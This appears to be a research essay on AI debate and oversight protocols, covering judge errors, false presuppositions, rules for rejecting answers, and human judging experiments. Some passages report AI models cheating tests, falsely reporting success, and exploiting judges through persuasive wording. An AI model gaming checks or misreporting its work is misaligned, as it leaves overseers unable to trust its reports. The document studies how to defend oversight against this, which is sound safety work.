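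The oracle here is a fixed yes-or-no function that the formal definitions treat as the ground truth. If most people accept that there was a second test, the natural way to model them is with an oracle that returns yes for "The second test reduced the error". Suppose the log shows that there was no second test, and the estimator therefore assigns that sentence a probability of 5%. The prover challenges this as too low and gains 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points at the estimator's expense. The estimator would have lost only 0.05 if it had accepted the false premise and answered 95%. The paper still lists systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols in a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the main theorem.

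Later results mostly concern how much human judgement debate needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect, which is separate from how accurately people judge them. Its formula gives at most about 23 bits for a computation that a circuit of a million logic gates could perform.

Other recent protocols require arguments whose conclusions hold even if some answers are wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use one model instead of two. Their verifier can spot-check the model's work if changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the conclusion. They consider this a natural requirement because human judgement is "already error-prone", and suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. For the question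 about the second test, only a rephrasing that asked whether the test took place would help.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate protocol in which the challenger can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a topic are sound and support it, and the defender says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the defender has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. The challenger can pick at random one of the papers the defender counted as support, and has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. If the defender instead says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and the defender loses because the argument is too fragile.

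Requirements like these protect against a few scattered human errors, but a false presupposition can affect many answers at once. An argument with forty sub-questions that tolerates errors in 5% of them still holds with two wrong answers. If a dozen of the sub-questions mention "the second test" when there was no second test, people could get all twelve wrong for the same reason.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do the same job with substantially fewer queries than theirs. They conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption. Their concern is efficiency, but an overseer who wants to catch false presuppositions also has to drop it, because she needs to know how wording changes people's answers.

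## Letting an opponent overrule some of the judges' answers

In the debate protocols described so far, an opponent that knows there was only one test still loses if most people accept that there was a second, because people's answers settle the dispute. In his May 2025 post, Irving suggests giving the opponent a limited right to overrule those answers.

Like doubly-efficient debate, his protocol is a shortcut to the result of a longer procedure that would put every relevant question to people. Irving points out in a forum comment that people's biases can make the full procedure unsafe even without the shortcut. The procedure can correct for random noise by repeating the same question enough times, but it can get around systematic error only by asking different questions, such as how many tests the laboratory ran.

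Irving considers this demanding, because the procedure would have to avoid every question that people systematically get wrong. So he looks for a protocol that stays safe when people get some questions wrong and nobody knows which.

### A limited right to rewrite answers

The protocol assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. The fraction needs a distribution μ, which says how likely each question is to come up. If x is a question drawn from μ, the assumption is that

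probability that people answer x wrongly ≤ ε.

Two AI models then debate a statement, with Alice arguing that it is true and Bob arguing that it is false. Bob chooses a classifier, which is a rule that marks every possible question as accepted or rejected. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to people, Bob may replace their answer with any other. But the classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

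If the assumption is true, Bob can in principle reject exactly the questions that people get wrong, and so correct every answer. But he can also reject questions that people get right, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers. Irving states this result for debaters with unlimited computing power, and expects that with realistic debaters the protocol would allow only for sets of errors that have a short description. "Every question that mentions the second test" is short enough, so this limit may not matter much for false presuppositions.

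Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions about a town's water and ε is 1%, so Bob may reject up to ten of them. Alice could argue that the water is safe in three steps: the reading was under the limit, the second test reduced the error enough, and the limit applies to this supply. If Bob rejects one of these three questions and changes its answer from "yes" to "no", the argument fails.

Alice could instead argue that most homes have safe water, using tap samples from sixty homes, each with its own laboratory record. People check each record to see whether the sample is under the limit, and find that 50 of the 60 are. Bob rejects ten of those questions and changes the answers, which leaves 40. Overturning the majority would take 20 changes, so Alice wins.

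The three-step argument fails even if there was a second test and people answered all three questions correctly, so an overseer who adopts the rule gives up some true conclusions. Unless Alice can support each step in several separate ways, the overseer would give up many true conclusions in long arguments, because a forty-step argument fails if Bob rejects any one step.

A list of every question Bob rejects would be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to its saved state after every answer, so earlier questions can't influence later answers. The overseer can easily check that Cliff doesn't reject too much by drawing questions from μ and counting the rejections, without asking any people. But Cliff has to be able to identify in advance which questions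 to reject anywhere in the argument. Irving thinks this could be very hard, and isn't sure how to let Cliff work it out during the debate.

### A fraction of which questions?

The sixty-home argument survived because μ covered only 1,000 questions. If μ covered 100,000 questions, on every subject people ask about, the 1% limit would let Bob reject 1,000 answers. That is enough to reject the answers about all sixty tap samples and every other answer about the town's water, so Alice couldn't win with any argument that relies on people's answers about the water.

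Wei Dai makes this objection in a comment on the post. In his version, an oracle that determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop replaces the people. The debate is about one program, and μ spreads evenly over all programs. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can rewrite all of them, and Alice can win only by proving the result without the oracle. Wei Dai asks whether Bob can choose the classifier after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff, it seems he can, because the debate begins with the question and the copy of Bob comes afterwards. Irving replied to another of Wei Dai's questions but not to this one.

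An overseer could protect Alice by choosing a narrower μ, such as the questions that come up in debates about water. But the overseer then has to believe that people are rarely wrong about those questions, and Irving stresses this difficulty. People may do well on the questions they normally receive, while trained debaters ask very different ones. He imagines debaters whose questions cluster in the small region where people go wrong.

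For example, suppose people get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, and trained debaters draw half of their questions from those 100. People then get about half of the debate questions wrong. If Bob's allowance is 1% of the debate questions, Bob can correct only about a fiftieth of the errors. If the allowance is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can reject and correct all 100 wrong answers, but also gains Wei Dai's veto over any subject that makes up less than 1% of ordinary questions.

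The safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on the harder version of the assumption, which is about the questions people actually judge. An overseer can at least learn what those questions are by watching the trained debaters, as Irving notes, whereas she may not know what people are normally asked.

### How training finds the wordings that work

If a model is rewarded for getting its argument accepted and varies its wording, its questions can drift towards ones that people tend to answer wrongly, even if it has no plan to mislead anyone.

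Suppose that one wording in five wins most judges over to a false premise, as in the invented set with traps. A model that picks a wording at random fools the panel 20% of the time. If it tries ten wordings, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893,

or about 89%. The table gives the same calculation for rarer traps. It assumes that the wordings succeed or fail independently.

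| Wordings that win most judges over | 1 tried | 10 tried | 100 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The model also has to learn which wording worked, and it does so in training because the judges' verdicts supply the reward. If an overseer tested a random sample of wordings before training and found that only 1% fooled the panel, they would have measured the first column, but the trained model's behaviour could be closer to the last.

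Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same process to affect AI systems that do safety research. They assume the systems are not trying to sabotage the work, but training on human approval still removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. For example, if a model makes 100 mistakes, reviewers catch 80 and training eliminates those 80, the model now makes only 20 mistakes, but reviewers catch none of them.

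The evidence Bowkis and colleagues give on current models is weaker than their argument. On coding tasks that nobody could complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models under pressure produce work that looks finished when it isn't. But the developers measured both rates, so they could detect the behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

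They also describe a shared premise that reviewing papers one at a time would not expose. Ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, and all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. A reader who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. The theory has the same role here as the second test, since every paper can be sound given the theory even though nobody has asked whether the theory is right.

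An opponent may change whether more persuasive arguments make a judge more or less accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. To make a model more persuasive, they generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Choosing from more versions made the judge more accurate when two models argued against each other. When one model argued alone, it made the judge less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers became more persuasive by a larger margin than arguments for right ones.

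Those comparisons used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and selected among finished arguments, without any training. Later results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training by debate improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Setting ε without the true answers

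Irving wants assumptions about people that researchers can verify by experiment. Wei Dai asks how anyone could verify an assumption about ε, since many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against.

One of Irving's two ways to choose a value is to put more effort into answering a sample of questions, for example by giving a team of experts plenty of time, and to treat their answers as the standard. If people erred on 1% of questions, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one error about 95% of the time, so a sample with no errors would be fair evidence that ε is below 1%. This works only for the distribution that the sample came from. Irving notes that knowing μ is hard, and after more training the overseer would need a new sample.

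Extra time may not be enough by itself, because people who weren't rushed still accepted false presuppositions in questions like the one about Moses. The team's answers are a useful standard only if somebody has told its members to check what each question takes for granted.

Irving's other suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. He says this option "isn't amazing". It gives Bob as much power as he can have without stopping the system's progress, but the resulting ε doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. If the system becomes useless at 2% and people err on 5% of its questions, the overseer will choose an ε below 2%, which is too low to cover all the errors.

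Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, doubts that a single number, ε, can describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, rushed or facing questions too hard for them, and those mistakes are mostly random, whereas manipulation causes directed, predictable mistakes. A single ε does not distinguish between the two kinds, although Bob's right to reject questions is needed mainly for mistakes caused by manipulation.

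### What judges gain from hearing both sides

Nobody seems to have tested Bob's rejection rule on people, but several experiments have tested the more basic idea that an opponent helps people resist a wrong argument. They compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed.

Khan and colleagues used 21 human judges, selected for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* used 507 people and picked scientific topics that few of them would know, so about half began with a false general belief.

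| Experiment | One model arguing alone | Two models arguing against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (60% with no help) | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (before → after) | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* (before → after) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate did better in all three experiments. Final accuracy was highest among judges who could rely on verified quotations, which let them check claims about a story as the log lets them check claims about the laboratory. In the last experiment, judges with no such evidence ended only 8 points above guessing. Pooling helped there. When the researchers combined several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

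*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Michael and colleagues that gives one reason a lone adviser does badly. When human judges went wrong in consultancies, it was often because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent can bring back to the judge's attention.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* also comes close to testing a false premise. One of its topics was supersonic aircraft. A person who thinks no such aircraft ever existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research rather than an existing market. The debaters argued about the policy, but the researchers told them to stay consistent with one general view or the other, which brought the underlying false belief into the debate. Some judges then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared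 with 50.6% before the debate, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance. Correcting one claim may also correct another that rests on the same belief, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

### When the model is usually right

In all three experiments, the lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Real models are right more often than that, and people know it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was in fact right on 75% of questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

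In their preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with an early version of GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments that a language model had written for both possible answers. These people were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. The difference was not significant, and neither group did better than the model alone.

The longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports a benefit that the average doesn't show. When the model was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not. They were also less inclined to follow the model in general. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer had grown about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. Their probabilities matched the outcomes less well overall,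 because the model was right three times in four and trusting it usually improved a person's score.

A high score can mislead an overseer, because a judge who always agrees with a model that is right 99% of the time will score 99% and never catch a mistake. So the gain on the model's wrong answers matters more than the lack of an average gain. But the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and each person saw only one question that the model got wrong, so the result needs to be replicated before an overseer relies on it.

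People who beat the model when it was wrong often did so by getting it to contradict itself. In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer even though the model had got the question wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer this time. In another 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from different replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent. There would be no contradiction to find in a report that mentions the second test in a dozen places, always with the same date and result.

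In the main experiment, judges had more time and could search the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, researched it for about twenty minutes and gave a final probability. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 wrote to guide their research. These made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with the guiding questions and 74% without them.

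After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One participant reasoned that the answer had to be correct because nothing they had found specifically disputed it. The same reasoning would lead a judge to accept a second test that never happened, because the log just has one entry and nobody records that a test did not take place.

Experts later reviewed the research questions for the twelve problems that GPT-4 got wrong. They judged that only 39% of the questions, and 55% of those the model had marked as high priority, would help a non-expert towards the right answer. A model's own list of things to check is therefore a poor substitute for an opponent's, because the model had no reason to look for the weak point in its answer, whereas an opponent wins by finding it.

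Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods, not a debate over several rounds. They also write that they know of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat a capable model's own freely chosen answer. None of these experiments, including theirs, tested whether an opponent could expose a false presupposition planted in a question.

### Making the premise a question of its own

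Irving sets aside errors whose location is known and hopes that other methods can deal with them. False presuppositions fall partly into that group, because an overseer or an opponent can use the negation test to find where the premises are, even though the overseer doesn't know which ones are false.

The opponent's best move is then to point out that the argument assumes a second test and ask for a ruling on whether there was one, rather than argue about how much it reduced the error. The overseer shows the log to judges who have not read the original sub-question and asks them how many tests the laboratory ran. If they answer "one", she strikes out every step that depends on a second test.

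The direct question gives the overseer an answer she can check against the log, and it doesn't let Bob reject true premises without support. If Bob had the right to rewrite answers instead, he could also get rid of the second test by rejecting every question that mentions it, but the overseer would learn only that he had rejected them.

It also restores the conditions under which pooling works. Suppose 90% of judges who have the log count the tests correctly. That figure is invented, though counting entries is easy. A majority of five is then right 99% of the time, compared with about 25% on the original sub-question at the Moses rate.

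The number of extra answers needed depends on how often the opponent challenges a premise. A forty-step argument with five judges for each step takes 200 answers, and each challenge adds five. If the opponent challenges three premises at every step, that adds 600 answers, for a total of 800, four times the original number. When the opponent objects to everything, its objections also don't help the overseer decide where to look.

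The overseer can discourage this by penalizing failed challenges. If the opponent gains four points when a premise turns out false and loses one when it turns out true, a challenge raises its expected score only when it puts the chance of a false premise above one in five. A larger penalty reduces needless questions, but it also lets through more premises that the opponent doubts only somewhat. The overseer could also allow a fixed number of challenges per argument, as Irving's rule does with ε, although a model with access to the limit could include more false premises than the opponent can challenge.

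The direct question needs to be worded as carefully as the original. An opponent that wins when judges reject a premise could benefit from asking "Why did the laboratory never run a second test?", which presupposes that there was no second test. If the opponent can choose among ten wordings, training would find the ones that help it win, as it would for the other model. A fixed question that neither model can alter, such as "How many times did this happen, according to the attached record?", gives them less opportunity to influence the answer. The record also has to come from a source other than the model that wrote the report.

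Some premises can't be checked against any record. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide how relevant an experiment is to the safety of a new model. An opponent can point out that the argument assumes the experiment is relevant, and the overseer can ask about that directly, but experts may still disagree or share a mistaken view. Asking directly at least shows her that the conclusion depends on a judgement rather than a fact.

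The move fails completely if the opponent misses the premise too. Suppose it names a false premise half the time, and the panel otherwise does as well as before. The overseer then catches

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 25% = 62%

of the faulty sub-questions. If the opponent names the premise 90% of the time, she catches 92%, and if it does so 20% of the time, 40%. These figures are too high if the opponent tends to miss the same premises as the judges, because the panel would then do worse than 25% on the ones that are left.

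Choosing an opponent similar to Alice has an advantage and a drawback. In his forum comments, Irving argues that Bob needs to know what Alice knows. If the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or working material, Alice shouldn't be able to hide anything, but a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't answer. Similar models, however, tend to share mistakes, so a copy of Alice may find the phrase "the second test" as natural as Alice did. Rewarding the copy for finding a false premise should encourage it to look harder than a judge who is busy with the arithmetic. Trial debates with planted false premises could show whether this helps enough.
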